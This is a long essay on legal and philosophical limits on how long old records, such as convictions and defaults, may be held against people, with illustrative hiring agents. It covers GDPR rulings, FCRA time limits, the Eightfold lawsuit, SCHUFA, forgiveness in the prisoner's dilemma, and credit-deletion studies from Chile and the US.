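The European Union's highest court had already ruled on searches by name in *Google Spain* (2014). As Basu (2022) recounts in *The Importance of Forgetting*, the top results for Mario Costeja González were two newspaper announcements about the auction of his home, although he had settled the social security debts behind it. The court let the announcements stay online but required Google to remove its links to them. The German case put a similar duty on the publisher. Der Spiegel's company could not leave the whole problem to search engines, because publishers put articles online partly so that search engines will find them.

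Article 17 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to erasure, also called the "right to be forgotten". One ground for erasure is that the data are no longer needed for the purpose they were collected for. Exceptions include freedom of expression and data needed for legal claims. Another article lets member states make their own exemptions for journalism, which is why the German judges could apply their own constitution to the archive.

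EU law leaves no such room for search engines. In *Right to be forgotten II* (2019), published the same day, the Federal Constitutional Court therefore applied EU fundamental rights. It required courts to consider the publisher's freedom of expression even when the claim is against the search engine. In *Right to forget*, Härting (2019) considers this standard clearly different from the one in *Google Spain*. An employer's private notes on an applicant are not journalism, so the employer would need some other reason to keep them once they had served their purpose.

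These rulings establish that a true fact can stop deserving public attention. They give only brief reasons for this, and philosophers and privacy scholars have developed several arguments that go further.

### When punishment should end

One argument for forgetting is that a court sets a limit when it punishes someone. If employers and landlords keep rejecting the applicant because of the robbery, they add a burden for the same offence, and no judge has decided how heavy it should be or when it should end. Anyone who thinks the original sentence was fair should therefore think the total is now too much. *Data retention and the panoptic society* (Blanchette and Johnson, 2002) quotes the sociologist Gary Marx's warning that easily accessible files could create "a class of permanently stigmatized persons".

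The premise that a rejection is a punishment is doubtful. A care home that turns away someone convicted of assaulting patients may not want to make that person suffer. It has a duty to its residents, who can't easily protect themselves and never agreed to bear a risk so that a stranger could have a fresh start. When the risk is substantial, this objection seems decisive.

But an employer who rejects people for safety reasons has to base the decision on risk, and the hazard evidence shows that the risk after a single old conviction becomes low. If a warehouse still rejects the applicant at that point, while accepting others who pose the same risk, it can no longer justify the rejection on safety grounds. It is then acting on disapproval of the robbery, which does look like further punishment.

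### Room to change

The Federal Constitutional Court described freedom as something people exercise over time, by forming beliefs, making mistakes and moving on. Basu explains more fully why this requires other people to forget. Basu starts from the philosopher Hilde Lindemann's idea that a person's identity consists partly of the stories that they and others tell about them. People have a fundamental interest in shaping that identity, and a story that no longer fits gets in the way, as when a child comes out but the parents still think of them in terms of the future they had imagined. So others have a duty to let such stories go.

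On this view, holding on to the old story can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. That claim is controversial, but if an employer does act on the story, the applicant also has a more ordinary complaint. Basu also says that stronger considerations, such as the public's interest in misconduct that a whistleblower exposes, can override the duty.

Basu distinguishes several ways to forget. No-trace forgetting destroys the memory. Archival forgetting makes it less prominent but still recoverable. Siloing keeps it from affecting other judgements. An engineer could imitate these by erasing a record, ranking it lower in retrieval or blocking access to it for certain tasks.

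Basu concedes that if people could remember something without letting it affect them, there might be no duty to forget it, but replies that keeping a memory from having any effect amounts to treating it as forgotten. Nobody can easily check whether a human manager has done this, but a developer can test an agent by taking the robbery out of its memory and seeing whether its judgment changes.

A crime is also part of its victims' stories. The shopkeeper the applicant robbed may need others to acknowledge what happened, and may take official silence as a denial. The two people killed in the German case could no longer speak for themselves. Basu accepts that forgetting an atrocious crime can further insult its victims, and that some crimes should perhaps stay on record forever, even when a juvenile committed them.

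Basu's example from an Elena Ferrante novel suggests another limit. Lila wants to vanish without a trace, but her friend Elena writes down her story anyway. Basu thinks Lila has no right to demand that Elena forget she ever existed. Such a demand would be even harder to justify if an offender made it of a victim.

The victim has a good claim that the crime should not disappear from history. That is a reason to keep the court file and the newspaper article, but only a weak reason to keep every copy or to show one to each new employer, such as a supermarket that uses an agent to hire.

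### A clean slate as a reward

Blanchette and Johnson argue that policymakers tend to put the needs of institutions ahead of privacy when they treat privacy as an individual's wish. They therefore present forgetting as a benefit to society. Bankruptcy law, for example, frees debtors from their debts, but it also gives creditors an orderly way to recover what they can and returns entrepreneurs to business. Blanchette and Johnson doubt that sympathy for debtors would have been enough to get such a law passed.

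Their other examples include juvenile records in Virginia, as the law stood in the 1990s. The state automatically expunged a juvenile's record at age 29 for offences that would have been felonies if committed by an adult. For other offences, the record could be expunged at 19 if five years had passed since the last contact with the court. The argument for such rules is that people have more reason to stay out of trouble if doing so can clear their record than if a conviction counts against them for life, and that everyone benefits if fewer people reoffend.

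The size of the reward depends on the rule. Suppose a record lapses after seven clean years and a new conviction restarts the clock. Someone six years in would lose six years of progress by reoffending, while someone convicted last month would lose only a month. This rule therefore gives the weakest incentive just after a conviction, when the risk of reoffending is highest. A rule that deletes the record on a fixed date, whatever the person has done since, gives no such incentive. Economists have measured some of these effects using credit registers that deleted old defaults.

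The drawback of forgetting is that other people know less of the truth. Employers who see a blank record can't distinguish someone who has reformed from someone who never offended, so the reformed applicant gets no credit for ten difficult years. People also behave differently when they expect the record to disappear. Blanchette and Johnson accept that a society which never holds people to account over time will not produce responsible citizens. A complete archive also has uses beyond judging the person in it, which is why the German court protected the original articles.

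Withholding a fact is still different from asserting a falsehood. An agent can accurately report "no conviction on file that may be considered" when "never convicted" would be a lie. But even careful wording can reveal what is being withheld. Blanchette and Johnson describe how the credit bureau Equifax added a sentence to some reports explaining that the law barred it from reporting older information. Equifax did this only when it believed it held something unfavourable, and a judge at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, found that this broke the law. A notice about withheld information has to appear on everyone's report, or it reveals who has a record.

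### Information with an expiry date

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's *Delete* (2009) is the best-known proposal for building forgetting into computers. Paper files took up space and were hard to search, so institutions forgot a great deal without deciding to. Cheap storage made keeping records the default, and forgetting now takes effort. Mayer-Schönberger (2010) links this loss of forgetting to a less forgiving society.

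Under Mayer-Schönberger's proposal, users saving a file would enter a deletion date along with its name and location. The computer would delete the file on that date, which users could change at any time. In a talk reported in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?*, Mayer-Schönberger described the aim as making remembering "just a tiny bit more strenuous". He prefers this to a general law because each person can choose, and to self-censorship because people can keep speaking freely.

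Some critics prefer self-censorship. *When Folly Is Forever*, a review from the US think tank EPPC, recommends that people post less about themselves. That is sensible advice about party photographs, but it doesn't help the applicant, who did not publish the news of the conviction and can't retract it.

The proposal itself has a similar weakness when someone else holds the record. Whoever saves the information chooses the date, and in hiring that is the employer. The employer may choose 50 years, or extend the date the day before it arrives, and has a commercial reason to do so if its competitors keep their records. To protect the applicant, someone other than the employer would have to set the date or at least a maximum.

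An expiry date set when a record is stored also can't reflect what the person does later. An agent could set an early expiry date for its note about cash, since judgements become less reliable with age, and review the conviction when new facts arrive. This would keep the useful part of the proposal, which is that somebody has to decide, when making a record, how long to keep it.

### Can an agent forgive?

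Basu finds some truth in the phrase "forgive and forget". If a friend says they have forgiven you but mentions the offence at every dinner, you may doubt them. Basu concludes that full forgiveness involves at least putting the wrong out of the way. But one of Basu's own examples suggests that people can forgive without forgetting. Nima Veiseh has hyperthymesia, an exceptionally detailed memory of personal events, and says that because he can't forget, he has to genuinely learn to forgive. This is hard, but he doesn't describe it as impossible.

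A common philosophical account treats forgiveness as giving up resentment over an act that one still regards as wrong. On that account, nobody can forgive a wrong they neither remember nor know about. If an accident erased a shopkeeper's memory of a robbery, the shopkeeper would no longer resent the robber but would not have forgiven them. Someone who has forgotten the details but knows that a wrong occurred can still forgive it. Someone who forgave years ago and has since forgotten the matter still forgave. Monique Wonderly, whom Basu cites, argues that people can sometimes be justified in taking forgiveness back, which they can do only if they remember the wrong.

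If an employer's agent deletes its record of the applicant's robbery conviction and then finds the conviction in a new background report, it will treat it as new information. A decision not to hold the robbery against the applicant would still apply only if the employer had recorded it or had adopted a general rule that covered it. So an employer that wants to be forgiving may need its agent to remember more, including what the employer has already decided to disregard.

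Whether the employer is entitled to forgive is a separate problem. Basu quotes the philosopher Jean Hampton's comparison of forgiveness to a creditor cancelling a debt, and creditors can only cancel debts owed to them. On the usual view, then, the shopkeeper can forgive the robbery, but a stranger can't forgive it on the shopkeeper's behalf. In a murder, the person with the clearest right to forgive is dead, though some philosophers make exceptions for people close to a victim, because they were hurt too.

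Institutions can do several things that resemble forgiveness. A bank can forgive a default on its own loan, at least in the financial sense. A state can pardon an offender, which removes legal consequences but leaves the victim free to keep resenting the crime. An employer who had nothing to do with the robbery can decide not to count it against the robber, but that is forgiveness only in a loose sense, and the shopkeeper can still decide whether to forgive.

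The agent has even less standing to forgive. The applicant did not rob it, and it has no evident resentment to give up. It can carry out a forgiving policy set by people with the authority to set one, but if it told the applicant "you are forgiven", it would be claiming a right that belongs to the shopkeeper.

### Forgiving when records contain errors

Game theorists have a case for forgiveness that requires no view about resentment or standing. It comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs most often used, your score in each round is:

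| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) explains that when the game is played only once, evolutionary models predict that both players learn to defect. Repeating the game changes the prediction, because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, a famous strategy for the repeated game, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

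Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and so on. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) calls this a long vendetta. Further mistakes can end it or turn it into constant mutual defection. In the long run, even a small error rate lowers the players' average score to what they would get by choosing at random. With these payoffs, that is 2.25 instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

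Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability q. A larger q ends feuds sooner. Each defection provokes another with probability 1 − q, so a single mistake leads on average to (1 − q)/q retaliations. That is nine if q is 0.1 and two if q is 1/3. But if q is too large, the other player can profit by cheating.

Consider a player who cheats once and then goes back to cooperating. The cheat gains 2 points immediately, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the cheat 3 points. Cheating brings no profit as long as

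2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q ≤ 1/3.

A player who always defects gets 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise. This is no better than steady cooperation as long as

5q + (1 − q) ≤ 3, so q ≤ 1/2.

The first limit is stricter, so the most forgiveness that leaves no profit in cheating is one third. A set of lecture notes, *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies*, gives the general formula. If T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, then

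q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in 1992 that evolution can lead to roughly this level of generosity. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated their simulation with 121 strategies, each with some built-in error. Strategies that nearly always defected took the lead at first. A close relative of tit-for-tat had eliminated them by the 250th generation, and then strategies that forgave 10%, then 20%, and finally 30% of defections replaced it. The generous strategies needed this stricter one to eliminate the defectors first. In Nowak and Sigmund's runs without anything close to tit-for-tat, defection usually won.

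The best rate of forgiveness depends on how the game is set up. When Grim placed the players on a grid and let them play only their neighbours, the best strategy appeared to forgive two thirds of defections rather than one third. Other strategies also handle errors. A player using contrite tit-for-tat, which Boerlijst and colleagues analyse, accepts retaliation after its own mistake without hitting back. But the strategy fails when a player wrongly believes that the other has defected, and a false entry in a background report is that kind of mistake. Generous tit-for-tat can end a feud even if nobody knows whose mistake began it.

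The argument does not favour short memories either. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* finds that, when the benefits of cooperating are large enough relative to what players give up to cooperate, strategies that sustain cooperation become relatively more common as players remember more rounds.

The model fits a landlord's agent that deals with the same tenant every month. If the bank's records show a missed payment, the tenant may not have paid, or the bank may have made an error. The agent can let it pass, because forgiving a tenant who really has stopped paying costs the landlord a limited amount, and the agent will have new evidence at the next payment date.

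Hiring lacks most of these features. A rejected applicant gets no next move, so nothing that happens later can correct a mistaken rejection. The applicant never defected against this employer, and a new hire may be able to do far more damage than one bad round in a game. Overlooking one conviction in three at random would also treat identical applicants differently for no reason they could accept. Where the records are false, forgiving one in three would still leave two thirds of the people affected rejected.

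Applying to several employers gives the applicant repeated opportunities. If each of ten employers independently had a one-in-three chance of overlooking the robbery, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would. But if all ten relied on the same stored decision from one vendor, the chance would still be one in three.

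## Time limits on what credit and background reports may say

Some laws bar companies from reporting old facts to employers and lenders, rather than relying on employers and lenders to disregard them. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates the agencies that sell consumer reports. Section 605 of the act (15 U.S.C. § 1681c) lists items that an agency must leave out once they reach a certain age.

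| Item | Limit | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 10 years | The court's order for relief, which in a voluntary bankruptcy takes effect on filing |
| Lawsuit, civil judgment or arrest | 7 years, or until the deadline for legal action passes if that is later | The date of entry |
| Paid tax lien (a government claim on a taxpayer's property) | 7 years | The date of payment |
| Debt in collection or written off | 7 years | 180 days after the borrower fell behind |
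| Any other adverse item, except a conviction | 7 years | The date of the item |
| Criminal conviction | None | None |

The rule for unpaid debts sets a fixed start date for the time limit. Suppose a borrower misses a payment on 1 January 2020 and never catches up. The seven-year period starts at the end of June 2020, and the debt must leave reports at the end of June 2027. The period does not restart if the lender writes the debt off in August 2020 or sells it to a collector in 2023. Congress added this rule in 1996. Without a fixed start date, each new collector could present an old debt as a recent one. An agent's memory can also make old information look recent if the software dates a record from the last time the agent summarised it.

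Another provision excludes information because it is too new. If the nationwide credit bureaus know that a debt is a veteran's medical debt, they must leave it out of reports for the first year after treatment. They must also leave it out once the veteran has paid or settled it. By contrast, an ordinary credit-card debt that went to a collector can stay on a report for the full seven years, even if the borrower pays it the next day.

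### The exemptions

The time limits on reporting bankruptcies, lawsuits, arrests, liens, debts and other adverse items do not apply to reports for a loan or life insurance policy of $150,000 or more, or for a job with a salary of $75,000 or more. Congress last raised these thresholds in 1996, from $50,000 for loans and insurance and $20,000 for salaries, and did not link them to inflation. Prices have roughly doubled since then, and an ordinary mortgage now exceeds the loan threshold, so the limits protect fewer people each year.

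An employer can reasonably accept less risk when a mistake would do more harm, but salary is a poor measure of that harm. For example, a care worker earning $35,000 can do far more harm, because a resident could be hurt, than a web designer earning $80,000.

The exemptions also give agencies a reason to keep old items on file. An agency must leave a nine-year-old arrest out of a report for a $40,000 warehouse job but may include it in a report for an $80,000 manager's job. In agent-memory terms, section 605 blocks retrieval for certain purposes but does not require deletion.

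### Why seven years, and why convictions lost their limit

The law firm Outten & Golden and the non-profit Towards Justice filed the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* for the two job-seekers suing Eightfold AI. It quotes members of Congress on why they wanted to regulate these agencies. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, described a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking, marital trouble and adultery, and much of the information came from neighbours. The legislative record also includes a warning that computers could reduce a person's life and character to "impersonal 'blips'".

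These fears explain why the act lets people see and dispute their reports, but not why the limit is seven years instead of five or nine. The statute gives no reason. Congress can't have taken the figure from long studies of reoffending like the New York one, because that study followed people arrested in 1980, after the act passed. The same limit also applies to arrests, paid tax liens and unpaid credit cards, which are unlikely to all lose their predictive value at the same speed, so it looks more like a convention than a measurement. Congress cut the limit for bankruptcies from 14 years to 10 when it rewrote bankruptcy law in 1978.

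Convictions originally had a seven-year limit too, which ran from the disposition of the case, release or parole. Congress removed it in the Consumer Reporting Employment Clarification Act of 1998 and backdated the change to when the 1996 amendments took effect. The act's text again includes no explanation. Other parts of it made background checks easier for some employers, for example by letting trucking companies obtain an applicant's consent by telephone, so Congress was probably responding to employers who wanted to see older convictions.

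Treating a conviction more severely than an arrest makes some sense, since a court has established that the convicted person committed the crime. But proof that someone committed a robbery 30 years ago is not evidence that the robbery still predicts anything. The old rule was also closer to the criminologists' approach in one way, because it started the clock at release and so counted time in the community, although it ignored whether the person had offended again.

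### The applicant under federal and California law

Federal law lets an agency report the robbery conviction for the rest of the applicant's life. The arrest is a separate record, and for a job that pays less than $75,000, the agency normally has to leave it out once the applicant turns 25. If prosecutors had dropped the case, the agency couldn't mention it after that age. But this applicant was convicted, so leaving out the arrest makes almost no difference.

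California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975 is stricter, setting a seven-year limit on adverse information, including convictions. The seven years run from disposition, release or parole, as the federal period did before 1998. The act makes an exception for employers whom a government regulator requires to check older records.

The result depends on whether the applicant went to prison and when they were released. If they never went to prison, a California agency had to stop reporting the robbery when they were 25. If they were released at 20, it had to stop when they were 27. If they were released at 22, it could still report the conviction when they were 28.

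The seven-year limit happens to be close to the 7.7 years that Blumstein and Nakamura found for robbery at 18, but it lets reports include a burglary for about three years longer than their comparison with the general population justifies.

### What an employer's own agent may remember

Section 605 applies when an agency makes a report, and it doesn't require an employer to discard a report it already has. Suppose the applicant lives in California, left prison at 20 and first applied to this employer at 26. The agency could lawfully report the robbery then, and the employer's agent stored both the conviction and its line about not handling cash. When the applicant applies again at 28, a new report must leave the robbery out, but the agent can still retrieve it from its own memory.

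The time limits worked partly because remembering old information and searching for it took a lot of work. Employers could always keep old reports on an applicant in a filing cabinet, but an agent searches its memory every time that person applies. It may also be able to search court websites itself, which used to take so much staff time that employers paid an agency to do it.

Whether the act covers an agent's memory depends on its definition of a consumer report. A consumer reporting agency must communicate information that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living. Someone must use that information, expect to use it or have collected it to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose in the act. The act defines a consumer reporting agency as a business that regularly assembles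 or evaluates information about consumers in order to supply reports to third parties, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative.

The line about cash easily meets the parts about content and use, since it concerns the applicant's character and the employer uses it for hiring. But the employer isn't selling reports, and no third party receives one, so an employer's own agent that writes notes only for that employer almost certainly falls outside the definition.

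The act also excludes some information that a firm does pass on. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) quotes the exclusion, which covers information only about "transactions or experiences between the consumer and the person making the report". A former employer's note telling a new one that the applicant was often late is therefore not a consumer report. A bank can likewise report that a customer missed payments on its own loan. The robbery is different because the employer learned of it from an agency and had no dealings with the applicant when it happened. If the employer regularly sold such notes to other firms, this exclusion would not protect it.

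Before an employer rejects someone based even partly on a consumer report, it must give that person a copy of the report and a description of their rights. If the agent turns the applicant down at 28 because of a note it made from the report two years earlier, there is a good argument that the old report is part of the basis for the rejection. But the employer may not know this. The agent may have kept the note and deleted the report, leaving the employer with no copy to give and the applicant with no practical way to dispute the source.

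Federal rules require private employers to keep application records for at least a year, and California requires four years. These rules preserve evidence for people who later allege discrimination. An employer therefore can't delete everything immediately, but it could keep the records available for a lawsuit while withholding them from the agent that makes the next hiring decision.

### Eightfold and the vendor in the middle

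The position is less clear when a software company runs the agent. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, the two plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that its scores are consumer reports. Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through web addresses that included Eightfold's name. She got no interview. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold supplied reports without first getting employers to certify that they would follow the act, and that applicants had no chance to see or correct the information. These claims don't require the plaintiffs to show that a low score kept Kistler from getting an interview, or that the score was biased.

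According to Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, Eightfold combines the application with the employer's data, public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and its own data on other applicants. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the platform also gives applicants labels such as "team player" and "introvert". The case worries other vendors because the federal act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, plus punitive damages, and the California act allows at least $10,000.

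Eightfold moved the case to federal court. In its April 2026 motion to dismiss, which MLex summarised, it argued that it only makes software for employers' internal use. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the arguments on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when the firm published its account, around September.

The outcome of the case against Eightfold may depend on where the data comes from. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) suggests that a court could treat the tool as the employer's own scoring system if the employer supplies most of the inputs, or if the tool is integrated into how the employer makes decisions. But ZwillGen also points out that the FCRA has long covered reports containing opinions and predictions, so Eightfold can't escape it merely because an algorithm produces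 the score.

If Eightfold's description of its product is right, its software is more like a tool that each employer uses to analyze its own records. The plaintiffs describe something much closer to an agency, especially when they allege that Eightfold keeps an applicant's data from one job application and can use it for another. A recruiter at the second company would then receive a judgement based partly on data that company never collected.

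The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the act, took a position close to the plaintiffs' in a 2024 circular. As the complaint quotes it, a developer could count as assembling or evaluating information if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score, "including from other employer-customers or public data sources". That description would cover a vendor whose agent used one memory of the applicant for all its customers, but not a vendor that kept each employer's records in a separate account and used nothing else.

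FindLaw reports that the Trump administration rescinded the circular in May 2025, and describes the protection of job-seekers under the act as a legal grey area. Epstein Becker Green notes that withdrawing guidance doesn't change the statute, so the court can still reach the same conclusion. For now, vendors have neither the bureau's guidance nor a ruling in this case on whether the act covers their scores.

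If the plaintiffs won, the seven-year limits would apply, but it would remain unclear whether they cover scores based on old items. Section 605 bars a report "containing" an old item. Suppose a vendor's model gives an applicant 2.5 out of 5 partly because of a nine-year-old lawsuit, and the report includes the score but doesn't mention the lawsuit. A court might hold that the vendor has reported the lawsuit in another form, or it might read "containing" literally. On the literal reading, a vendor could avoid the time limit by turning old facts into scores, and an applicant who saw only the score couldn't tell that this had happened.

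### SCHUFA and the copied register

European law puts more limits on what a firm keeps in its own memory, because the GDPR covers almost any organisation that processes personal data, including employers, whether or not it sells reports. The organisation needs a legal ground for keeping the data and must not keep them in identifiable form for longer than their purpose requires. The GDPR sets no general limit in years, so courts have had to decide how these rules apply to particular records.

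On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice decided two joined cases, C-26/22 and C-64/22, about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. German courts had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency. The state published each release in an online register and deleted the entry after six months. SCHUFA copied the entries and kept the copies for three years, following an industry code of conduct. SCHUFA refused when the two people asked it to delete the copies.

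The court held that a credit agency can't keep such an entry for longer than the public register does. A release from debt is meant to let someone take part in economic life again, but lenders treat a record of it as a bad sign. German lawmakers had weighed the debtor's interests against the public's need to know and settled on six months, and SCHUFA could not use an industry code to set a longer period. The court left German judges to decide whether SCHUFA could lawfully hold a copy even during those six months. Earlier that year, SCHUFA had already cut its own period to six months.

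The American ten-year limit on reporting bankruptcies and the German six-month limit start at different times, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. The American period starts near the beginning of the bankruptcy, while the German one starts with the release, which usually takes about three years to obtain. The German entry about the release therefore disappears roughly three and a half years after proceedings start, which is still far less than ten.

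Under the judgment, a company that copies an entry from a public register must delete its copy when the register deletes the original. Otherwise deletion would achieve little, because every company that had read the entry could keep the contents. A developer could apply the same rule to an agent by storing the source's deletion date with each fact and with any summary the agent makes from it. This works only where the source has a deletion date, and many American court files have none unless a court or a state seals them.

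In a separate case about SCHUFA on the same day, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR when a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant credit. The agency can't avoid the rules on such decisions by pointing out that the lender had the final word. Under that reasoning, Eightfold's argument that it only supplies software to employers would be harder to defend, at least where employers rarely look past the score.

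German courts then disagreed about how far the retention ruling went. In April 2025 an appeal court in Cologne held that SCHUFA had to delete records of unpaid bills as soon as the debtor paid, because a separate public register of debtors removes entries on proof of payment. Germany's highest civil court overturned that decision in December 2025. It held that the register's period did not automatically apply, because SCHUFA had received these records from creditors, not from the register. The court accepted that an agency may use standard periods based on a typical balance of interests, as long as a person with unusual circumstances can ask for a different result.

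### Fixed limits or case-by-case judgement

Some results of fixed limits are hard to defend. Suppose one Californian has a single burglary conviction from six years ago, and another has five convictions, the most recent from eight years ago. Neither went to prison. Under the seven-year limit, employers can see the first person's conviction but none of the second person's. Yet the New York and Dutch studies leave little doubt that the person with one burglary is the lower risk.

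Section 605 also doesn't take later behavior into account. Each item has its own time limit, so a borrower who defaults again in the sixth year doesn't extend how long the first default can be reported. This makes the rule easy to apply, but a limit that restarted with each new default would give borrowers more reason to avoid one.

Case-by-case judgement can take all of this into account. California's Fair Chance Act, in force since 2018, requires employers to consider how serious an offence was, how much time has passed and what the job involves before they rely on an applicant's criminal history. An employer must therefore at least consider the ten years since the applicant's robbery.

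But a rejected applicant may have little recourse if the employer did consider those years. The law firm Littler reports in *California Courts Cannot Second-Guess the Outcome of an Employer's Individualized Assessment* that judges can't replace the employer's conclusion with their own. They can only check whether the employer followed the procedure. That check is much weaker when an AI agent makes the assessment, because the agent can write a sensible paragraph about the offence, the elapsed time and the job for each of 5,000 applicants, whether or not those factors affected its decision.

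Where courts review the outcome, they can be very slow. The man in the German archive case waited ten years for a ruling that only sent his case back. He also had to draw attention to the conviction he wanted people to ignore. Under a fixed limit, an applicant doesn't have to make a case to anyone and knows in advance when the record will stop appearing.

Cost used to be a strong argument for fixed limits, because a lender couldn't study every borrower's history. Agents weaken that argument, since a well-calibrated model could estimate each applicant's current risk for very little money. This would work much better than a fixed limit for the burglar and the person with five convictions. But a risk estimate would not settle how long society may hold a true fact against someone, and an employer that chose the model, its risk threshold and the records it uses would still be making a decision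 in which it has a stake.

A legislature can combine the two approaches by setting a maximum age after which an agent may not use a conviction, and requiring an individual estimate before then so that a low-risk applicant doesn't have to wait for the limit. The German ruling of December 2025 follows a similar pattern, with a standard period and room for exceptions. For jobs such as care work, the law could allow older records, as California does when a regulator requires the check. The maximum would have to bind the employer's own agent as well as the reporting agency. An auditor could test compliance by searching the agent's memory for anything past the date. This should include notes like the one about cash, which don't mention a conviction and could be found only if they were linked to their source.

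Any time limit on reports will hide some records that still predict trouble. A lender who can't see an old default may charge a higher rate to everyone who looks similar, including people who have always paid on time. Anyone setting a limit has to weigh that cost against the benefit to the person with the record.

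## What happened when credit registers deleted old defaults

Credit registers offer some of the best evidence on who this harms, because they cover millions of people and governments have sometimes made them delete many records at once. Economists call such a deletion a natural experiment. Lenders suddenly know less about the same borrowers, so an abrupt change in lending probably comes from the missing information.

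### How other borrowers end up paying

Suppose a lender makes 100 loans of $1,000, of which 80 go to people who have never defaulted and 20 to people who have. In the first group 3% will fail to repay, and in the second 7%. The lender loses the whole loan each time, and competition keeps its fee equal to the expected loss. A lender that can see past defaults charges the first group $30 and the second $70. If a law hides the defaults, the lender has to charge everyone the average:

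(80 × 30 + 20 × 70) / 100 = $38.

Each past defaulter saves $32 and everyone else pays $8 more. The total savings and the total extra payments are both $640, so at this stage deleting old defaults only moves a cost from one group to the other. Economists call this pooling.

Suppose eight of the 80 safer borrowers decide that a loan isn't worth $38 at the new price, while two more past defaulters now want one. The lender makes 94 loans, and the average expected loss rises to (72 × 30 + 22 × 70) / 94, or about $39.40. The fee has to rise again, which may drive away more of the safer borrowers. This is adverse selection. It shifts money between borrowers and also prevents loans worth making, since the eight who left were willing to pay the $30 that their loans cost to provide.

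### Chile's deletion of 2012

In February 2012, a Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of anyone who had owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in total the previous December. It covered 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults, and made their credit reports look like those of people who had never defaulted. According to press reports, the law was meant to help people whom the 2010 earthquake had pushed into financial trouble. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues traced its effects in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2019), using data on every bank borrower in the country.

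New borrowing by people with a default rose by 46% relative to borrowing by people without one. Some of that increase could reflect less borrowing by everyone else, so it doesn't show whether total lending rose. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict each person's chance of default, once with the deleted records and once without. They then compared people whose apparent risk changed by at least 15% with those whose risk hardly changed.

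| Apparent risk after the deletion | People | New borrowing per person over six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 2.1 million | Down 14,000 pesos (6.4%) | Down about 30 billion pesos |
| Fell | 608,000 | Up 17,000 pesos (11.8%) | Up about 10 billion pesos |

Borrowing across the two groups therefore fell by about 20 billion pesos ($40 million), or 3.5% of the total. The median interest rate on small loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from 26%, while rates on large loans did not change.

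This calculation assumes that the deletion had no effect on the comparison group. Liberman and colleagues checked this by comparing people in that group whose defaults were just below the 2.5 million limit with those whose defaults were just above it. Only those below the limit had their records deleted, but both sets of people went on borrowing about the same amounts.

The people who lost most from the deletion resembled those who gained most in everything except the deleted default, and borrowing fell proportionally more for people on low incomes. Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, told Chicago Booth that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help" (*Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*). The team also simulated deleting borrowers' gender, and apparent risk rose mainly for women, because lenders had counted their gender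 in their favour.

The invented fees of $30 and $70 are close to the Chilean figures. Expected default was 2.9% in the safer group and 6.9% in the riskier one. The researchers' model put the pooled rate at 3.5%, nearer the lower figure because the safer group was larger and borrowed more per person. In the same model, the loss from adverse selection grew by 66%. The deletion's gains could match its losses only if lenders had large profit margins, and even larger ones on risky borrowers.

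Chile's law hid defaults from the previous month as well as those from years before, so its effects are a poor guide to the effects of deleting only old records. Banks could also still see defaults on bank loans through the banking regulator. The law mainly hid unpaid store cards, utility bills and bounced cheques from them. Liberman and colleagues estimated that deleting the bank defaults as well would have roughly doubled the net fall in borrowing.

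### American bankruptcies after ten years

The ten-year limit on reporting US bankruptcies is a better test of deleting old information. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, followed about 44,000 people with a bankruptcy on file. The law sets the removal date regardless of what the person did that year, so Musto could compare people whose record had been removed with people whose bankruptcies were more recent.

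When the bankruptcy was removed from their files, people whose credit scores were already just below the middle of the population moved past another 19% of it. Their total credit card limit rose by roughly $1,800 more than it otherwise would have. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, because the rest of their file still made them look risky. So even after ten years, lenders treated a bankruptcy as important information about someone whose record was otherwise good.

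The gain in scores disappeared within about a year. By 18 months the scores were lower than the original ones had predicted, and these borrowers later had more debt and more late payments than expected. Musto concluded that the deletion had led lenders to give them too much credit. This part of the evidence is weaker because it compares former bankrupts with people who had the same score but no bankruptcy on file, and the two groups may have differed in ways the score didn't measure. The month-by-month data included only 96 people whose bankruptcy record was deleted, and by 24 months the difference in their scores was no longer statistically significant.

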